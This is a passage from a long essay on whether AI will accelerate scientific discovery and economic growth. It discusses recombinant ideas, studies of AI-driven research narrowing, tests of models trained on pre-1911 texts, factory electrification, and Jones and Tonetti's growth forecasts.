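A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 200 make 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of groups of three increases even faster, from 161,700 to about 1.3 million. The money and people available for testing combinations don't grow nearly as fast. Weitzman concluded that in the long run, growth depends on how many ideas people can develop, because they will never run short of ideas to try. American patents are consistent with this, since new combinations of technologies kept multiplying after 1870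 even as new kinds of technology became rarer.

Most combinations, such as a steam turbine with penicillin, are worthless, however. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas and test 100 pairs a year. If 2 per cent of the pairs work, they get two new ideas, which form 201 new pairs with each other and with the old ones. After the first year, the number of untested pairs has grown from 4,950 to 5,051. At that rate, the researchers will never run out of pairs to test.

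A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs to test. If only one pair in 1,000 works, testing them all gives about five new ideas. Those make 510 new pairs, which yield one further idea about half the time, and the field then stops at 105 or 106 ideas. The stock keeps growing only if there are more ideas than the number of tests needed for one success, which here is 1,000. At the same success rate, a science with 10,000 ideas could keep growing indefinitely. Weitzman's argument is therefore strongest when researchers can combine ideas from many fields, and it weakens if the untested pairs are worse than the ones people chose to try first.

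On this view, a quick way to discard bad combinations is worth more than another source of ideas. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes an example from Microsoft. With a supercomputer alone, its researchers could have looked at perhaps 1,000 candidates. When they used AI to screen out the poor ones first, they got through 32.5 million in 80 hours. A stock of 45 ideas contains about 1,000 pairs, and a stock of about 8,060 contains 32.5 million. Screening 32,500 times as many candidates therefore covers all the pairs in a stock about 180 times as large.

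That works only if a program can score the candidates. In 1990, no program could have scored the combination of a bacterial defence system with gene editing, because there were no earlier examples to learn from. A program trained on past successes may give its lowest scores to the odd combinations that start new fields.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent, and its labels for a sample largely matched those experts had assigned by hand.

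Individual scientists who used AI had better careers, and AI may have helped. They published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not use it and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63 per cent narrower than batches of other papers did. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. This suggests that many teams were building on one popular result without taking much notice of each other, and some may have duplicated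 work.

The main reason seems to be data. Scientists used AI most where plenty of data already existed, and a topic's earlier impact and its funding made little difference. Questions about how natural phenomena began, for example, tend to have little data and so attract less research that uses AI.

The narrowing is small: AI papers cover 4.63 per cent less ground than other papers. That doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed by as much, because when fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, other scientists still cover the rest. Science as a whole would be at risk of narrowing if nearly everyone used AI and few people kept working on topics that lack data.

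Hao and colleagues also accept that they can't fully establish causation. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, although the advantage persists among people with similar early careers. The method misses any use of AI that a title or abstract doesn't mention. Most of the period they studied predates chatbots, so the common tools were programs that classify data or images. Those need large datasets, whereas a model trained on the literature of several fields might lead a scientist into an unfamiliar one. The first figures for generative AI resemble the older ones, but they cover only a few years.

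Bianchini and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in over five million AI papers from 2000 to 2024. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers used. After allowing for differences such as authors' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated the chance of novelty at about 5 per cent for papers using neither AI nor supercomputing and 16 per cent for papers using both. Again, the best-equipped teams may have been the most original anyway, and few papers used both. The two findings are also compatible. If a hundred teams each introduce a new term while studying the same well-documented proteins, each paper can be novel even though the teams are all working on a narrow range of topics. That would be consistent with reports from scientists in Google's survey that AI encouraged safer projects.

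### Do breakthroughs use up their own field?

A successful method may also attract so many researchers that too few remain to develop the next one. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted an idea as established once at least ten papers a year had used it two years in a row, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard.

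They followed ideas through three breakthroughs: AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012; the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models; and large language models. After each of the first two, the share of new ideas jumped and then fell. The number of living ideas rose towards a higher ceiling each time and then dropped below it, slightly after AlexNet and much more steeply after the Transformer. For large language models, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching a ceiling.

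Attention narrowed over the same period. Lu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. It stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, 54 per cent ended in AI.

Two complete cycles and part of a third are too few to show that stronger breakthroughs fade faster, and Lu and colleagues say that the last period is too short for a firm conclusion. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a fashionable product name counts as much as a new theory. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted includes a term for decline, so it describes the fall without explaining it. The latest figures may also be too low. An idea from 2024 needs ten papers in 2025 to count, but the data date from December 2025, when databases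 had probably not listed all of that year's papers.

Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology. New ideas surged with cryo-electron microscopy, which takes pictures of frozen molecules, and surged again, more weakly, after AlphaFold. But the number of living ideas then grew strongly. They suggest that AlphaFold mostly revived questions that had gone dormant because nobody could solve the structures involved. This fits Kohli's description of AlphaFold as removing a "root node" bottleneck, one that holds up many other problems. Reopening abandoned fields is useful even if it produces few new terms.

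Computer science has since provided a counterexample to the gloomier reading. Theory's share of computer science papers shrank up to 2025 as AI's share grew, but in 2026 AI systems produced some of their most important results in theory. The concentration on AI thus eventually helped a field that had lost ground to it. Companies can also assign AI agents to unfashionable topics that young scientists would avoid for the sake of their careers. Whether this restores variety depends on how differently the agents think.

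### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Reviving an old question is different from asking a new one. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Hassabis asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go, or whether one could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or a conjecture. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, he proposed a test in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on knowledge from before a 1911 cut-off and see whether it arrived at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

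In *LLMs can't jump*, Hassabis's colleague Zahavy (2026) predicts that a language model would fail. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which draws conclusions from given rules, and induction, which finds rules in many examples. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. Zahavy thinks Einstein needed an intuitive jump because he had too few observations for induction and could not deduce his starting assumptions. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of this jump and suggests that AI needs a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

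The history of the ether illustrates the difficulty. Physicists believed that light travelled through this invisible substance, but in 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether and adjusted the theory. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide the effect of the Earth's motion. Once developed, his theory made the same predictions as Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, which did not need the ether. Training a model only to predict measurements would therefore not have favoured Einstein's theory over Lorentz's.

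For general relativity, though, a 1911 cut-off makes the test easier, because Einstein had already made the most famous jump. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, and he published the idea, so a model with all the physics of 1911 could read it. The mathematics of curved spaces also existed, and Einstein learned it from a friend in 1912. Other physicists were already looking for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity. The remaining work was a long search for the right equations, which could be checked against Mercury's orbit. The orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gave 18, and the final version gave 43. A 1906 cut-off would make the test much harder and closer to what Zahavy has in mind.

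### What models trained on old texts can do

Several teams have built models trained only on old texts, with little success at discovery so far. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on material from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Hla reports that the model usually failed, and that it tended to imitate the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related. Even a correct answer on general relativity would have been weaker evidence of discovery, because Hla had given the model the thought experiment of a person in a lift, which Einstein used to develop the theory.

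In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question but don't report testing the model on it. They did test whether the model could learn to program, although it had never read about a digital computer. Given a few examples of modern code, it solved some very simple problems. In one, it was given a program that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write one that shifts them back. It changed a plus sign to a minus, which suggests that it had grasped the idea of an inverse.

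It is difficult to keep later information out of the training data. Despite filtering, the model picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions. Ordinary machine transcriptions of old books are also full of errors, and models trained on them learn only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on careful human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70 per cent.

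The models are also small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as able as the first ChatGPT. A model of that ability could not do research even with modern knowledge. So if the models fail Hassabis's test, the reason may be a shortage of old books, and the failure would be weak evidence about the best AI of 2026.

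A different experiment avoids that problem. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity it had learned. They report that it had learned a different, wrong law for each system. The experiment shows a model can learn useful patterns without finding the simple rule behind them. But this specialised model learned from orbits, and a system that can also read, calculate and test its own equations might do better.

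A fair test must be one that developers cannot prepare for. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and provides everything people knew before it, and nothing later. The committee should also count wrong answers, because a system that proposes 10,000 theories of gravity, including Einstein's, leaves most of the work to whoever must pick the right one.

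### New constructions for old questions

The proofs of 2026 are better evidence of originality than the old-text models, because they come from the strongest systems and answer previously unanswered questions. Mullainathan calls the May disproof of Erdős's conjecture a genuine conceptual advance. He says the AI introduced small new abstractions along the way rather than simply searching through possibilities, but that, unlike Einstein, it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

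General relativity also combined an existing principle with existing mathematics, so the contrast with Einstein is weaker than it seems. But the ideas it combined were much less closely related, and physicists had to change their notion of space and time to accept it. In Weitzman's terms, AI has shown that it can find valuable combinations that specialists missed, at least where a proof checker can reject the bad ones with little computation. That makes Zahavy's claim of a structural barrier harder to defend, but it doesn't refute it, because people had chosen the definitions and the questions in advance.

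The enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found may be the closest example of AI raising a question, because the agents picked out a pattern that needed explaining. If the system proves as useful as CRISPR, AI will have helped to open a field.

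## From discoveries to technology and growth

Premise 6 of the argument about AI is that discoveries will be put to use. The electrification of American factories is the best-studied example of how long that can take. Engineers had working motors and power stations by the early 1880s, so the discoveries factory owners needed already existed.

### Why factories were slow to use electricity

In 1900, about twenty years after Edison's lamp, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) takes these figures from a 1990 article by Paul David, the economic historian whose explanation Gordon adopted.

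David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. In a factory that ran on steam or water, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors usually kept this arrangement, using each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then remove the heavy shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and place the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

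The full gain therefore required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $80 per tonne of goods to run, and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory costs $60 per tonne to run, plus $30 to pay off the building and machines. The new factory uses better technology, but switching would raise the owner's costs by $10 a tonne. If cheaper electricity cuts the new factory's running cost to $45, its total cost falls to $75, and replacing the old factory saves $5 a tonne.

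Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from small plants. Wages also rose once mass immigration from Europe ended. Relative to other prices, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more after 1920 than a decade earlier, so saving labour became more valuable. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. TFP in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

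Cheap reasoning might have led engineers to the better layout sooner, but it could not have made a sound building worth demolishing. AI may spread faster than electric motors did because it runs on computers that offices already have, but offices can also adopt it without changing how they work. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the time people spend checking AI's output a "verification tax". In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with citations that AI had made up, and opposing lawyers caught the errors. A firm that drafts with AI but checks everything the old way is like a factory with a new motor on its old shafts. It would gain more by reorganising the work so that mistakes are easy to find, as mathematicians have done with Lean.

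### Weak links

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and no single invention seems to have changed that rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones, who proposed the general equation for new ideas, asks why computers didn't change it. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls slow steps like this, which hold back the rest of the work, "weak links".

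*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model of the whole economy. Output requires many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. More of one task is a poor replacement for another, just as extra windscreens don't help a car factory that is short of engines. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well tasks can replace each other. If σ is 0, extra output of one task is worthless without more of all the others, while if it is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

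Suppose some set of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP suddenly becomes free and unlimited:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

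When σ is 0.5, the calculation is the same as Amdahl's law for a research project in which reasoning takes no time. Jones used the example of software in a talk in May 2026. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer.

The last two rows depend heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones's evidence that σ is low includes computing's share of American output, which has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent since the mid-1980s. Computers took over more tasks in those years, which should have raised the share, but their prices fell so fast that the share hardly moved. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a growing part of their income on it as it got cheaper.

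The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all pay. If all cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent instead of 19 per cent (shown as 1.2 in the table). Even a one-off gain can mean very fast growth if it comes quickly. A 48 per cent gain adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over twenty years, and about 14 if it is spread over three.

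### How much automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths by 2023. They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no further tasks after 1950. At least 87 per cent of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Their equation shows why:

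TFP growth = capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement) + other sources

Improvement here means getting better at a given task. With average figures for the period, this growth is 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1, or about 1.2 per cent a year, where 0.35 is capital's share of income. If machines keep improving but never get new tasks, the tasks they already do become so cheap that capital's share shrinks towards zero, and most of the growth disappears.

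The 87 per cent is much less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. They call this measurement "heroic". The loss falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines could have improved by as little as 0.1 points a year more than people, instead of 3.6, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much.

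If the finding is roughly right, the effect on growth depends on what kind of discovery AI makes routine. Each improvement in how well machines answer a question they can already answer, such as what shape a protein takes, would add less than the last. To sustain faster growth, AI would have to keep taking over new kinds of work, in laboratories and outside them.

### Slow growth or an explosion around 2060

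*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an earlier paper by Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, showed that slow tasks can prevent explosive growth even if AI automates the production of ideas. It built on Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of an economy's spending. Jones and Tonetti add numbers, using a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research.

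Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a steady 2 per cent. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model no longer describes reality at that point, but growth would be extraordinarily fast well before then. This runaway growth doesn't happen if people must always do some essential tasks. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year.

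A rough formula shows which path an economy is on:

strength of feedback = (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

The automation rate is the percentage of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. In the historical pattern it is 1.7 per cent, and the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or slightly under 1. In the computer industry it is about 4 per cent, and the feedback is about 2. If the feedback is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes, provided that machines can eventually take over nearly all tasks. An automation rate of just 1.8 per cent would raise the feedback above 1, so we can't tell from the model whether growth will explode if past patterns continue. Judging by the model, though, any explosion would then be very far off.

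The estimates have also changed within a few months. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February presentation in which explosive growth came only after a 75-year delay. The March version put the explosion around 2060. By Jones's talk in May, projected growth for 2040 in the fast case had risen to 13 per cent. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. The fast case also starts from growth of 4.2 per cent in the 2020s, well above what the United States has had, so its dates would move back if the acceleration began later.

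### Is the model too slow?

Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. At 1.7 per cent a year, machines need 21 years to take over 30 per cent of the work people still do, and at 4 per cent a year they need about nine. Many AI researchers expect that shift to happen much sooner.

The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts economic growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will outperform people at any such task that growth requires. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That criticism is fair, but the blog's own forecast relies partly on METR's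 time horizons, which are weak evidence about robots.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier draft, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies aim their research at whatever costs them most, as American manufacturers did when wages rose in the 1920s. It also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. The lack of digital workers matters less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task. The objection about aiming research is more important, though research aimed at a weak link doesn't always succeed. Drug companies spent years working on the right problem in the 1990s and found no new antibiotics.

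Economists who use other models also disagree about how much growth a given amount of automation would produce. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggests that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of them. If that is right, even the computer industry's historical rate of automation could bring a boom within about a decade.

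### How fast was the special century?

Income per person grew at about the same rate during the special century as it has since, according to a chart described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Gordon's slowdown is clearer in output per hour, because falling working hours held back income per person for much of the special century, and large numbers of women entering paid work raised it after 1970.

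At 2 per cent a year, income rises about sevenfold in a century. The table compares this with some forecasts, ignoring population growth.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Income after 15 years | Time for a sevenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | American average since 1870 | 1.3 times | 100 years |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.8–2.1 times | 40–50 years |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei | 4–8 times | 14–21 years |
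| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | 51 times | 7–8 years |

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas regard themselves as very optimistic about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an example. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Although they are the sceptics in this debate, their baseline growth rate is more than twice that of the special century.

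They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. They may instead spend their money on work too messy to automate, on services they want from another person, or on scarce goods such as land.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest in producing it.
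4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. But they are not independent, because AI that can do almost any job can probably do research too. The first and fifth assumptions are therefore likely to be both true or both false, which makes the chance that all five are true higher than multiplying their separate probabilities would give.

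Some forecasters would also dispute that growth needs all five. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* expects most of the gain to come from AI doing ordinary jobs, which could bring rapid growth without a wave of discovery. If so, a boom would be poor evidence that discovery had sped up. However, the economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that AI could add most to growth by helping research.

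Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent is near the top of the range his own company's economists consider. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which Jones helped to write, describes three scenarios for 2030, in which American GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year only in the last scenario, which would probably require AI that improves itself and companies that adopt it quickly. Some economists who reviewed the work thought that scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

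Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Winning would be little evidence for their main claim, because they would also win if growth reached 12 per cent.

### What people expect

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also have a financial and personal interest in success, and those who responded may have been the most enthusiastic. In mathematics, which has no Nobel prize, AI has arguably reached a comparable level already.

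The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) look much more cautious. The institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

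These results are compatible, because one brilliant result in one field could satisfy Anthropic's question, while the panel's question requires AI to excel at every office job, including those with little data and no clear measure of success. Someone could reasonably expect the discovery in 2028 and the broad milestone in 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics. On the narrower question of when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

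Forecasts of growth depend less on AI's abilities than one might think. In a large survey of economists and AI experts, described in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents expected American growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 if AI advanced extremely fast by 2030, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025. Differences between the scenarios for AI's progress explained only 5.2 per cent of the variation in the forecasts. People who imagine the same AI still disagree about how the economy will respond to it, so another impressive proof is unlikely to settle the argument.

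The public may expect faster growth than the specialists do. Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults five questions about AI's abilities and adoption. Its model shows that the typical answers imply an economy 10 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, which means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth each year. However, the respondents did not forecast growth themselves and may not have realised what their answers implied.

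### Indicators to watch

Four measures could show over the next decade whether discoveries are reaching ordinary life. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements.

| Indicator | What would count for a return | What would count against |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs approved in the United States, about 47 a year in 2015–2024 | A five-year average above 60 | Still around 50 in the mid-2030s, although many more candidates enter trials |
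| Time from first human trial to approval, often about ten years | Six or seven years for the same diseases, with no rise in drugs withdrawn later | No change, or longer waits because trials lack volunteers |
| Age of the science behind new products | More discoveries from the late 2020s in use within ten years than from earlier decades | A growing stock of discoveries, with products that still rest on much older work |
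| US TFP growth, 0.64% a year in 1970–2014 | A ten-year average near 1.9%, as in 1920–1970 | Below 1% in the mid-2030s, although most companies use AI |

The number of drugs approved each year varies a lot, from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018, so a single good year means little. Approvals also reflect research from about a decade earlier, so a flat count before the early 2030s would be weak evidence that AI isn't improving drug discovery. Companies could raise the count by paying for more trials, so the share of candidates that succeed is a better sign that the science has improved.

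The average length of clinical trials can fall even if the science has not improved. Trials of treatments for infections take less time than trials for lung scarring, so the average drops if companies shift from lung scarring to infections. It also drops if regulators accept early signs of benefit in place of real outcomes, so it matters whether approvals are later withdrawn.

Researchers can estimate the age of the science behind a product by checking when the papers cited in its patents were published. But the average age falls whenever discoveries become more common, even if each takes as long as before to reach use. Suppose half of all discoveries take 5 years to become products and half take 25, so the average is 15 years. If discoveries become five times as common, then ten years later new products based on quick discoveries will outnumber those based on slow ones by five to one, and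 the average will have dropped to about 8 years. It is safer to count how many of a given year's discoveries are in use ten years later. AI may also find uses for old, neglected papers, which would do a lot of good but raise the average age.

Changes in TFP growth take the longest to detect. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, a three-year average is still uncertain by almost 0.9 points, and a ten-year average by about 0.5. Short booms can also mislead, as the computer boom around 2000 did. The choice of measure matters too. In the latest figures Frey gives, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose by only 0.2 per cent over the year.

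If TFP rose quickly while drug approvals and the age of the science stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that AI was doing existing work more cheaply, as Epoch AI expects. The opposite could also happen. Jones's essay, as Conversable Economist summarises it, suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. A drug that gave people ten more healthy years after retirement would change their lives more than most inventions of the special century did, but it would barely raise TFP.
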